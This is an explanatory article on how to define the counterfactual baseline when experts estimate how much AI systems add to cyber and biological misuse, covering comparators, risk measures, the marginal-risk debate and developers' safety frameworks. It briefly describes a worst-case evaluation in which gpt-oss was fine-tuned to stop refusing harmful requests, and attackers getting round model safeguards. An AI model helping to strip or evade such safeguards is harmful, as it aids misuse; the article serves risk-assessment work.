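# Defining the counterfactual baseline when experts estimate how much AI adds to misuse

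## What an uplift estimate compares

An uplift estimate is a judgement of how much access to an AI system changes the chance or scale of deliberate harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack. AI developers and governments use these estimates when deciding whether to release a system and which safeguards to put around it. Each estimate compares a world with the system to a world without it, and nobody can observe both. A workshop convened by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) on generative AI and the information environment listed the choice of baseline as one of four foundational questions for measuring what the technology has changed.

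### Why experts have to estimate it

Analysts can count common harms, but biological attacks are far too rare for that. Transformer's magazine article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest such attack in modern US history, and that no real AI-enabled attack had yet happened. Cybercrime leaves many more records, but few tie a loss to an attacker's use of AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) judged AI-specific incident reports too scarce for robust quantitative analysis.

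Even a complete record of last year's ransomware losses would show only what happened with AI available. To learn how much AI added, an analyst would need to see the same year without it. A randomised trial is the nearest substitute. In a "human uplift study", researchers give one group an AI system, withhold it from another, and compare how both perform the same task. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies or were running them, and the interviews show the method's limits. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so students or professionals stand in for them. The trial can cover only a few of the routes an attacker might take. It also measures only task performance, not how many people would attempt an attack.

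That leaves expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements, with their uncertainty, from people who know a subject. *Recommended methods for the collection of clinical expert judgment in rare diseases* uses the term only for quantitative information and calls qualitative information "expert opinion". Other fields have long relied on elicitation. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on protocol development for EFSA generic scientific assessments* assigns it mainly to quantities that primary studies do not directly supply, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, cite its use in the nuclear field and argue that early models of AI risk must also rely heavily on elicitation because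 historical precedents are lacking.

Researchers who work on expert elicitation make fairly modest claims for it. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* defends it as one of the few options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that almost none of the available choices of method had much empirical support. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide to one widely used procedure, concedes that nobody can ensure that experts' beliefs are accurate, and recommends checking them against trial data once the data arrive. For misuse that check is mostly unavailable, because an uplift estimate compares a world with AI to one without it, and only one of them happens. A failed prediction may therefore never reveal that a question about uplift was badly posed, so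 the people who write the question have to get it right beforehand.

### The world without the system

*Uplift* is the change in an outcome of misuse that access to an AI system causes, measured against a stated baseline. The *counterfactual baseline* is the world in which that system is absent and everything else is as specified. The specification includes the *comparator*, the set of tools the actor has in the baseline, which might be no AI at all, internet search only, or the AI already on the market. A *level estimate* is a figure for one world alone, such as a 20% chance of success. An uplift estimate compares two level estimates, one for the world with the system and one for the baseline.

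The same AI system can have different uplift estimates depending on the baseline. Suppose an actor attempting one step of an attack has a 20% chance of completing it with no AI, 32% with existing AI, and 40% with a new system that a developer is considering releasing. If half of such actors use existing AI today and half use none, the average chance in the present world is 26%. The new system's uplift is then 20 percentage points compared with no AI, 8 compared with existing AI, and 14 compared with the present world.

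A related term, *marginal risk*, means the risk a system adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* to analyze open models (those whose weights anyone can download). They asked what such models add relative to older technology, closed models or some other reference point, real or hypothetical. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use the term in much the same way in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They say that an open model that replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds very little marginal risk, but that most current evaluations still don't make the comparison systematically.

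"Existing tools" can include AI in both of those works, but "marginal risk" doesn't always mean a comparison with existing tools. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase for the risk added when every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI, compared with a baseline in which attackers have no AI or have AI too weak to help. In the example, that difference is 20 points, while a comparison with existing AI gives 8.

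"Baseline" can also mean two things. Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control condition, the comparison group inside one trial, from the baseline, the reference point for comparing uplift across studies or over time. A trial's control group may have only internet search, while the policy question concerns people who already have a chatbot. Such a trial can be sound and still measure uplift from the wrong starting point for that question.

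### Three readings of "normal use"

Someone drafting a question for experts may prefer plainer words and ask what a system adds over "normal use", meaning whatever the actors in question would ordinarily have and do without it. The phrase appears to have no standard definition in the uplift literature. The closest is probably a footnote in which Paskov and colleagues describe "human baselines" as reference points anchored to prevailing human capabilities or workflows, but the footnote does not specify whether a prevailing workflow includes AI.

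One expert may take normal use to mean ordinary work without any AI, which is the 20% world. This reading sounds the clearest, but what counts as AI is ambiguous and changes over time. Web search now comes with AI-written overviews, so an actor with "only a search engine" may still have some AI. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues made a similar point about programmers, who had autocomplete long before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

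Another expert may think of ordinary work with the AI already available, and start from 32%. Someone else may picture the world as it is, where some actors use AI and some don't. That baseline is a weighted average. If *s* is the share of actors who use existing AI,

baseline = *s* × 32% + (1 − *s*) × 20%,

which gives 26% when *s* is one half. Let the share rise to three quarters and the baseline becomes 29%, so the uplift from the new system falls from 14 points to 11 although neither the new system nor the old ones have changed. The formula also treats users and non-users as equally able. If the abler actors took up AI first, their chance without it would be above 20% and the simple average would mislead.

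The world *with* the system must be defined just as carefully. The 40% figure is based on every actor adopting the new system. If the half who use no AI today continue to use none, the average is only 30%, and the uplift over the present world is 4 points.

### Points, ratios and odds

Three common measures express the gap between a baseline chance *p*₀ and a chance *p*₁ with the system. The difference in percentage points is *p*₁ − *p*₀. The ratio is *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the odds ratio is [*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₀ ÷ (1 − *p*₀)]. If the chance rises from 20% to 40%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.67, and the odds ratio is 2.67.

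| Baseline | Chance in the baseline | Chance with the new system | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2.0 | 2.67 |
| Existing AI | 32% | 40% | 8 points | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| Present mixture | 26% | 40% | 14 points | 1.54 | 1.90 |

An uplift given as a percentage can mean percentage points or a relative increase. In their pilot study of malware creation, Murray and colleagues illustrate the method with an expert who raises the estimated chance of success "by 5%". The study's baseline without AI was 25%, so the new estimate would be 30% if the expert meant percentage points, or 26.25% if the expert meant a relative increase.

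The best measure depends on how the estimate will be used. A difference in percentage points gives the extra successes per hundred attempts. A ratio stays the same when the probability of one step is multiplied by the probability of the remaining steps. If AI raises the chance of one step from 20% to 40%, and the remaining steps succeed together 10% of the time, the chance for the whole attack rises from 2% to 4%. The ratio is still 2.0, but the difference has shrunk from 20 points to 2. But a high baseline limits the ratio, which can't exceed 1.25 from a baseline of 80%, however capable the system is. Murray and colleagues didn't ask for uplift on cyber probabilities with a baseline above 85%, reasoning that such estimates would add little. The odds ratio has no upper limit, which makes it useful for comparing easy steps with hard ones, but few people think in odds, and it is easy to misread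 an odds ratio of 2.67 as "2.67 times as likely".

### From a chance to expected harm

The chance of success is usually one term in a longer product:

expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success.

Murray and colleagues build their cyber models from these four risk factors and express the result as expected economic damage per year. To continue the invented example, suppose the single step is the whole attack, 50 actors each make two attempts a year, and each success causes $1 million in damage. Expected harm is then $20 million a year with no AI, $32 million with existing AI, $26 million in the present world and $40 million with the new system.

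Those figures vary only the chance of success, but AI may well change the other factors too. If the new system also let each actor make three attempts a year instead of two, expected harm would be $60 million, three times the no-AI figure, even though the chance of success had only doubled. Murray and colleagues name these effects separately: "efficacy uplift" for a better chance of success, "volume uplift" for more attacks, and "target uplift" for the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims. An expert who hears only "uplift" might have any of them in mind.

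All four factors have to describe the same scenario. An analyst would mix scenarios by taking the number of attempts from recent crime statistics, which include some attackers who already use AI, and the chance of success from an estimate that assumes no AI. Multiplying four averages also assumes that the factors vary independently. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a weakness of their models, because more actors may try an attack when it becomes more likely to work.

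### When nobody states the baseline

Experts who leave out the baseline can appear to disagree when they don't. Two experts who accept all four numbers in the example may report uplifts of 20 points and 8 points, then argue about the system's capabilities even though they agree on them. Kapoor and colleagues describe something close to this in biosecurity. Some researchers had shown that open language models could produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, while others replied that the information was already on the internet, and both can be right. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. They attribute much of the disagreement about open models to studies that had implicitly examined different parts of the problem. Giving experts a baseline number helps, but they may still answer different questions. Murray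 and colleagues gave the experts in their pilot the 25% figure and still had to exclude two people's answers, after follow-up discussions confirmed that they had misinterpreted the question.

False agreement is harder to catch. Suppose two experts both answer "14 points". The first has compared the new system with the present mixture and believes it raises the chance from 26% to 40%. The second has compared it with no AI and believes it raises the chance from 20% to 34%. If both put the chance with existing AI at 32%, the first thinks the new system adds 8 points to what is already on the market, and the second thinks it adds 2. They disagree about what the developer most needs to know, but because their answers match, nobody has a reason to ask which baseline each one used.

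A correct estimate can also be applied to the wrong decision. Suppose a developer deciding whether to release a system is told that the uplift is 20 points. Withholding the system would leave actors where they are today, at 26% on average, so at most 14 of those points depend on the release. Conversely, a government planning its defences against AI-assisted attacks in general would miss the 12 points that earlier systems had already contributed if it used the 8-point figure.

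Companies' safety rules can define uplift against one baseline and measure it against another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that sets its threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", and faults it for putting no number on "material". The framework would measure uplift with trials that compare people who have the frontier model with people who don't. If the public tools include AI and the control group has none, the trial will measure something like 20 points of uplift when the uplift relevant to the threshold is 8.

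Measuring every release against existing AI can hide the total increase. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound across successive releases even when each one looks acceptable, and an expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called the gradual shift in reference points a "boiling frog" problem. In the example, a reviewer who compared each generation of AI only with the one before it would see a rise of 12 points and later a rise of 8, but would never see the total rise of 20.

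## Choosing the world to compare with

A useful baseline is the world that would result if the decision-maker chose differently. For a release decision, that world includes the AI that attackers already have. A government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has added to the risk of attack needs to compare with a world without AI, even though no decision could now bring that world back. There are five main candidate baselines.

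### No AI

A comparison with a world without AI gives the total that AI contributes to a type of harm. It suits long-range planning, such as deciding how much to spend on defences against AI-assisted crime, and it gives estimates made in different years the same baseline.

Murray and colleagues, several of them at SaferAI, an AI risk management group, use this comparator in the nine cyber models they published in December 2025. Their baseline allows attackers only AI of negligible benefit, defined as AI that can't solve even the easiest of the benchmark tasks used to calculate uplift. Those tasks come from Cybench, which has 40 puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from bug-bounty programmes. The researchers compare this baseline with a world where all attackers use AI fully and have complete access to its dangerous capabilities, either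 by getting around a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open one.

If experts define the baseline by what the AI can do, they don't have to argue about what counts as AI. An attacker with code autocomplete presumably stays in the baseline world, because autocomplete alone won't solve a Cybench task. But the baseline world may have ended earlier than it seems. Murray and colleagues cite the fact that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was solving only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024 as a sign of how little AI could then do for attackers. That score is still five of the 40 tasks, and unless all five were easier than anything in the cyber models, an attacker with GPT-4o was already outside the baseline.

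In their companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues define the baseline slightly differently, as the risk without the use of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The difference hardly matters for cybercrime, but it would in biology, where Transformer distinguishes chatbots from biological design tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold would still exist in a world without LLMs, but not in a world without AI.

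The main danger of this comparator is that readers will attribute the effects of all earlier systems to the latest one. A developer would make this mistake if it treated the 20-point gap in the earlier example as the effect of its own release.

### Internet and textbooks only

Much of the early debate about AI and biological weapons was over whether a chatbot could tell people anything they couldn't look up. Comparing AI with the internet and textbooks addresses that question directly, and is convenient because researchers can give a control group only a browser.

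Company rules also use this comparator. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework sorts models into three tiers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The lowest tier covers models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". It also includes models that give minor uplift or lower barriers for experts, so a model can be somewhat more helpful than a search engine and still qualify.

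According to Transformer, early sceptics held that LLMs couldn't give bad actors knowledge that traditional search engines didn't already make accessible. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, replied that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between typing a question and getting a synthesized answer, and hunting for the pieces yourself and probably failing. The sceptics compared what information exists, but an uplift estimate needs Götting's comparison of what a person ends up with, since a fact the actor never finds doesn't improve the chance of success. The sceptics still have a point about skilled actors. A chatbot might raise a novice's chance of success from 20% to 32% but an expert's only from 80% to 82%, because the expert would have found most of the material anyway.

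Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the harm it could lead to is "net new". A harm is net new if the same kind of attacker, spending the same money, couldn't do as much damage using today's other tools but no frontier AI. An attack that a specialist could always have carried out can therefore still be net new for a novice.

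The weakness of an "internet only" baseline is that the internet keeps changing. If one expert using this baseline pictures today's web, including AI-written overviews, and another pictures the web of five years ago, they will start from different estimates of how likely misuse is to succeed.

### The tools of a past year

Naming a year removes some of that ambiguity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". The OpenAI governance framework repeats the 2021 clause for its middle tier. Outside misuse, OpenAI measures AI's help with AI research against what its own researchers could do in 2024.

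The text gives no reason for choosing 2021, but the year falls just before ChatGPT. A fixed year suits a threshold that should mean the same thing at every release, because models from 2025 and 2030 are compared with the same baseline, and a competitor's launch can't raise it.

The words "unlimited access" mean that the imagined novice of 2021 never runs out of time, money or library subscriptions, as real novices do. This raises the baseline chance and lowers the uplift, so an expert who overlooks the phrase will probably report too much uplift.

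A 2021 baseline also includes some AI, since OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2020. The net-new test explicitly excludes frontier AI, but the clause in the High threshold doesn't. The clause also holds all tools at their 2021 level, including those unrelated to AI. Suppose cheaper laboratory services since 2021 would by themselves have raised a novice's chance of success from 20% to 24%. If the novice now reaches 40% with a new model, a comparison with 2021 gives a gain of 20 percentage points, but the model and its predecessors can account for at most 16 of them.

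Evaluators may also compare against a different year from the one stated. The OpenAI governance framework's examples for the middle tier include information that a non-specialist would struggle to get "via open internet or manuals", but the example gives no date. Someone who tests a model against today's internet will be using a different baseline from the one in the clause. The gap between the two grows each year, and it gets harder to find experts who clearly remember what a novice could do with the older tools.

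### AI already released

The natural comparison for a release decision is with the AI that attackers can already get. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI was about to publish in August 2025. Because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene after publication, the team gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to "differential harm", the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology.

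The team tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could, simulating an adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. It trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and then trained it further on biology and on hacking exercises. The team compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both fields.

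The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was generally stronger than the open models, though often not by much. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on tacit laboratory knowledge, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 on a test about laboratory protocols, and had a statistically significant lead over all rival models on a new troubleshooting test. In separate tests run with SecureBio, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed "minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models" in biology, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

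Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison was uneven. They didn't retrain the rival models as they had gpt-oss, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. Equal treatment would probably have narrowed gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens their conclusion. A more serious limit is that test scores don't measure a novice's chance of success. A lead of 3 to 5 points might leave that chance unchanged or raise it appreciably, and the researchers did not set out to settle the overall level of risk.

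Anyone who compares a system with released AI also has to decide whether the safeguards on that AI work. Wallace and colleagues tested a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, as an upper bound on what an adversary might get by tricking the public version. If the public safeguards hold, attackers get less than that. Suppose an actor's chance of success is 32% using existing AI with its safeguards defeated, 24% with them intact, and 40% using a new open model. The new model adds 8 percentage points if the existing safeguards fail and 16 if they hold.

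Comparing only capability can miss other kinds of uplift. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI says the model matches the earlier GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. If the same held for attacks, an expert who compared only what the two models can do would find no uplift over Astra, but the lower price could still let attackers make many more attempts.

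The AI already available also changes over the period a decision covers. If one developer holds back, a rival may release an equally capable system six months later. In the earlier example, expected harm is $26 million a year in the present world and $40 million once every attacker has the new system. Over the first year, a release therefore adds $14 million if no rival would have brought about the same change, but only $7 million if a rival would have done so halfway through. However, every developer can easily point to an expected rival, and such predictions are hard to verify.

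### The present mixture

Comparing with "existing AI" means assuming that every attacker uses it. Police forces and insurers who want to forecast next year's losses need a baseline that reflects the actual mix of attackers who use AI and attackers who don't. The cyber models of Murray and colleagues largely avoid this mix because most of their statistics come from before attackers had widely adopted AI. A team that repeated the exercise with 2026 figures would unavoidably have the mix in its data.

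Counting users isn't enough to describe the mixture, because people use AI so differently. Transformer notes that a small percentage of power users have worked out how to run their professional lives with AI agents, while most people ask chatbots what they would have Googled three years ago. Suppose half of all actors use no AI and have a 20% chance of success, 40% are casual users with a 28% chance, and 10% are heavy users with a 48% chance:

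baseline = 0.5 × 20% + 0.4 × 28% + 0.1 × 48% = 26%.

The overall rate is still 26%, as in the simpler example, and users still average 32%. But a defender who plans around the average will underestimate the tenth of actors who succeed almost half the time. An expert who answers "26%" may be picturing this population or one in which all users are alike, and a new system could affect the two populations very differently.

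### What developers' rules compare with

Companies' written rules seldom use the same comparator throughout. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, but its High threshold for cybersecurity gives no baseline year. A model can reach the cybersecurity threshold by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". "Existing" could mean existing without AI, or existing on the day the model is released. Under the second reading, a new model can't reach the threshold by removing a bottleneck that earlier models have already removed.

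OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two, depends on what a model can do by itself, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It involves no comparison with a baseline. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at this level on September 1, 2026, and that Terra meets the threshold too. Terra might have seemed to add little if it had been compared with Astra, but Astra's earlier arrival made no difference under the absolute test. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra in place for Terra. An absolute test avoids the problem of a drifting baseline, but it doesn't estimate how much risk a model adds.

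When deciding on safeguards, though not when setting thresholds, OpenAI uses a baseline that changes with other companies' models. Its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the risk those models already pose, including any public evidence of how the companies protect them. The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's framework covers cases where a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the release, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

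Fortune (2025) reported this as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower than that summary suggests, since it concerns the level of safeguards and sets conditions for changing them. But those conditions are weaker than they look, because OpenAI only has to stay more careful than the least careful developer. Also, "meaningfully increase" has no numerical threshold and is judged against the current world, so several adjustments could each pass the test and together add a good deal of risk.

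These clauses may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the rules was coming. Help Net Security was still citing the April 2025 version in late October.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also separates what it will do alone from what depends on rivals. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes some commitments in version 3.0 that hold whatever competitors do. Models that reach Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds keep at least a set level of protection, including classifiers, access controls and security controls. A rival's careless release can't lower that minimum, although it can under OpenAI's clause.

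Anthropic says in its history of the policy that version 2.1 added a threshold for capabilities that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. That summary identifies who receives the uplift but not which tools they would have without it, which is a problem for anyone drafting a question about uplift. A state programme has laboratories and trained staff, so its baseline is far above a novice's, and an estimate made for novices would be of little use. The framework quoted earlier does specify a comparator, because it counts only uplift beyond public research and tools, but that comparator changes as what is publicly available changes.

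### The dispute over marginal risk

The case for a moving baseline, which Kapoor and colleagues helped make in their 2024 work on open models, is that policymakers err when they blame a model for misuse that search engines and older software already allow. Restricting a model that adds nothing burdens its legitimate users without making attackers less capable. It may also draw attention away from measures that would stop an attack regardless of the tools used.

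Critics answer that the test fails when people apply it repeatedly. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases compound. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards whenever a release multiplies an attacker's chance of success by more than 1.5. The chance is 20% with no AI, and each of five successive releases multiplies it by 1.2.

| Release | Chance of success | Rise over previous release | Ratio to previous release | Ratio to no AI |
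|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | – | – | 1.00 |
| First | 24.0% | 4.0 points | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| Second | 28.8% | 4.8 points | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Third | 34.6% | 5.8 points | 1.2 | 1.73 |
| Fourth | 41.5% | 6.9 points | 1.2 | 2.07 |
| Fifth | 49.8% | 8.3 points | 1.2 | 2.49 |

No release comes near the threshold when compared with its predecessor, but together the releases multiply the chance by about 2.5, and the third crosses the threshold when compared with no AI. In general, if each release multiplies the chance by *r* and the threshold is *T*, the first release to exceed the threshold under a fixed baseline is the first *n* for which *rⁿ* exceeds *T*, while no release exceeds it under a moving baseline as long as *r* stays below *T*. A limit of 7 percentage points per release, rather than a ratio, would have caught the fifth release even with a moving baseline, because equal ratios produce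 increasingly large steps in points.

The moving baseline also favors small steps. A developer that went straight from 20% to 49.8% would need the extra safeguards, but one that got there in five steps would not. This can happen without anyone gaming the rule. OpenAI says in its framework that it can now develop and deploy better models more often than ever, and more frequent releases tend to mean smaller steps. It can also happen across companies. If five developers each release one model, each can truthfully say that its model added little to what was already available.

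Defenders of marginal risk can reply that blocking the fifth release wouldn't undo the first four. It would keep the chance at 41.5% instead of 49.8%, and the decision affects only that difference. This reply is strongest for open-weight models because, as Transformer points out, nobody can roll back dangerous capabilities once they are online. It is weaker for closed models, whose developers can withdraw them or add safeguards later. Treating every earlier closed release as permanent rules out those options without discussion. Critics can also argue that if a release is irreversible, its contribution to the total risk should be counted before it happens.

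A fixed baseline fails in a different way, later in the sequence. A sixth model that merely copied the fifth would score 2.49 against a baseline of no AI and fail the test, although withholding it would achieve nothing. After the third release, every model of at least equal capability fails, so the test can no longer distinguish a release that makes things worse from one that doesn't.

Since the two baselines fail in different ways, reporting both is the obvious remedy. An assessment of the fifth release would report that attackers with the new model have 2.5 times the chance they would have without AI, and 1.2 times the chance they have with the previous model. The larger figure helps determine how much protection society needs against AI-assisted attacks in general, including safeguards on models already in use. The smaller figure helps estimate what this release would change. For the copied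 model, the figures would be 2.5 and 1.0, showing that the danger is real but that blocking the copy won't reduce it.

A regulator could go further and limit the running total. Because ratios multiply, their logarithms add, so a release with ratio *r* uses up a fraction ln *r* ÷ ln *T* of a limit *T*. With the numbers above, a release at 1.2 uses 45% of a limit of 1.5, two releases use 90%, and the third goes over. This is unfair to the third developer, because the limit restricts only its release although its model added no more than either of the two before it. Developers who expect this have a reason to release sooner.

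Analysts can report both the total uplift from AI and the uplift added by a step in capability without asking experts twice as many questions. Murray and colleagues estimate risk at several levels of AI capability, all against the same baseline without useful AI. Each estimate gives the total uplift at that level, and comparing two levels shows how much the step between them adds. This works only if the experts had the same baseline in mind at every level.

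## Writing the baseline so that experts imagine the same world

When a team chooses its comparator, it settles only part of the baseline. Two experts can both compare a new system with existing AI and still picture different attackers, targets and deadlines. To prevent this, the team has to describe the baseline in enough detail that the remaining gaps don't matter.

### What the statement has to fix

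A baseline statement should fix nine things, because each of them can change the answer by itself.

- Actor and skill. Experts from different fields will picture different people when they read "moderately skilled", so it is better to give a qualification or a number of years' experience. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put the share who could already complete a certain laboratory task at about 20% for people with a relevant doctorate, but at only about 1% for science graduates.
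- Tools. The list should cover everything the actor has, including things that aren't AI. If a trial bars its control group from printed textbooks, and the AI learned from textbooks, part of the measured uplift comes simply from having a textbook. The AI needs a full description too. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that most risk modelling would assess a whole system, including its tools, its interfaces and its scaffolding (the software built around a model), rather than the model alone.
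- Skill in using AI. Someone who has worked with AI daily for a year may get far more out of it than someone who has opened it twice.
- Safeguards. The statement should specify whether the AI refuses harmful requests and whether the actor can get round the refusals. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a 2025 trial by the non-profit Active Site, which used some models with their biosecurity safeguards removed. A forecaster who pictured the public versions would have had a weaker tool in mind.
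- Time allowed. AI may only speed up work that the actor would have finished anyway. Suppose an actor's chance of finishing within a week is 10% without a system and 30% with it, while the chances of finishing within a year are 50% and 52%. The uplift is 20 points with the short deadline and 2 with the long one.
- Target and defences. The same attacker will do better against a small firm than against a bank.
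- Calendar date. Tools, prices and defences all change, so "today" means something different to an expert who answers in March and a reader who uses the answer in December.
- Earlier steps. If an attacker completes the preceding step only half the time, a 26% chance for the current step becomes 13% for the two together.
- What may adapt. Attackers may try more often once they know that AI helps, and defenders may respond. Righetti assumed that a large rise in success would double the share of science graduates who make an attempt, from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million a year. An expert who assumed that the number of attempts stays fixed would leave this effect out.

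### A vague question and a complete one

Suppose a team asks, "How likely is a moderately skilled attacker to break into a company's network without the new AI system?" Readers A and B both assume today's mix of attackers and agree that one attempt succeeds 26% of the time now and would succeed 40% of the time with the new system. However, Reader A thinks the question is about one attempt, while Reader B thinks it is about a year in which the attacker makes two. Reader A therefore answers 26%, while Reader B answers with the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − 0.26)², or about 45%, if the attempts are independent.

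| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One attempt | A year with two attempts |
| Chance without the new system | 26% | 45% |
| Chance with the new system | 40% | 64% |
| Uplift | 14 points | 19 points |

A 19-point gap between the two baselines would at least prompt questions. But suppose Reader B also assumes that the attacker must first find a suitable target and does so half the time. The chance of success per attempt falls to 13%, and the chance over a year is 24%. The two readers now appear to agree, although they are thinking of different tasks over different periods.

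A complete statement might read as follows. All its details are invented.

> The actors are 50 people, each with two years' experience as a professional programmer, no training in computer security and $5,000 to spend. Each works alone and makes two attempts during 2027. Before each attempt, the actor has chosen a target company that has 200 to 500 employees and installs security updates within 30 days of their release. An attempt succeeds if the actor can read files on the company's internal network within 30 days of starting. All actors have the open internet, printed books and commercial software. Half of them also use AI systems that anyone could buy or download on 1 January 2027, and have used such systems at least weekly for a year. The other half use no AI apart from the summaries that search engines display. The two halves are otherwise equally skilled. AI developers' safeguards work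 as well as they did on 1 January, and actors may try to get round them. Nobody outside its developer has the new system, and no other developer releases anything more capable than the AI available on 1 January. Actors may change their methods as they learn, but the number of actors, the number of attempts and the companies' defences stay the same. Of the 100 attempts, how many would you expect to succeed?

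An expert who accepts the figures in the running example would answer 26. The team would describe the world with the new system by repeating the text and changing only the sentences about who has and uses which AI. It would also have to decide how well the actors use the new system, because nobody can have a year's practice with a system released that day, and half of these actors have no practice with any AI.

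### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts test a definition by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact, past and future, but won't guess what anyone meant. The definition passes if the clairvoyant could answer without asking for clarification. The team's vague question fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask how skilled the attacker is, what counts as breaking in and how long the attacker has.

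For a question about uplift, the clairvoyant also has to see the world that doesn't happen, so the question has to specify when and why the two worlds diverge.

One of the AI thresholds in Righetti's report is a good example of a testable condition: a randomised trial finds that frontier AI increases by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who complete a specified laboratory task within three months. A clairvoyant could look for that trial, but to judge whether "AI gives meaningful help to novices", they would have to ask how much help, with what and to whom.

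Even so, experts can read the trial condition in different ways. It covers science graduates but not people with doctorates. Righetti judged that AI that helped the graduates so much would probably help the doctorate holders too, and raised their rate from 20% to 40%. Another expert could accept the same condition and keep that rate at 20%. If the panel is estimating total risk, the team has to decide what happens to the other groups or ask about them separately.

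Passing the test doesn't make the answers accurate either. In the Active Site trial, 153 novices attempted three core laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with only the internet and others with LLMs as well. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The internet-only group was a well-defined baseline, but the forecasters overestimated how well it would do. Their median forecast was that 12% of the group would complete all three tasks, and the virologists' median was 30%. The actual figure was 6.6%.

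### Several worlds "without AI"

In causal inference, an effect is the difference between the outcome under a treatment and under a control. The treatment and the control each have to be defined well enough to have a single outcome. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has argued for this requirement in his work on well-defined interventions, and in 2008 he and Taubman illustrated it with obesity. People can lose the same amount of weight by dieting, exercising or having surgery, and these may affect their risk of death differently, so "the effect of obesity on mortality" could mean several things.

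"Without AI" has the same problem. It could mean that nobody ever built the technology, that attackers lose it today, or that volunteers agree not to open a chatbot during a trial. In a trial, the rest of the world still has AI, including the people who write the web pages that the control group reads. The table gives invented chances of success for three versions, assuming a 40% chance with the new system in each.

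| What "without AI" means | Chance of success | Uplift from the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has ever had AI, including defenders | 20% | 20 points |
| Attackers have never had AI, but defenders have it | 15% | 25 points |
| Attackers lose AI today but keep the skills and software they gained from it, and defenders still have AI | 18% | 22 points |

Each row is a legitimate control, but only the third comes close to what a government could achieve by cutting attackers off now.

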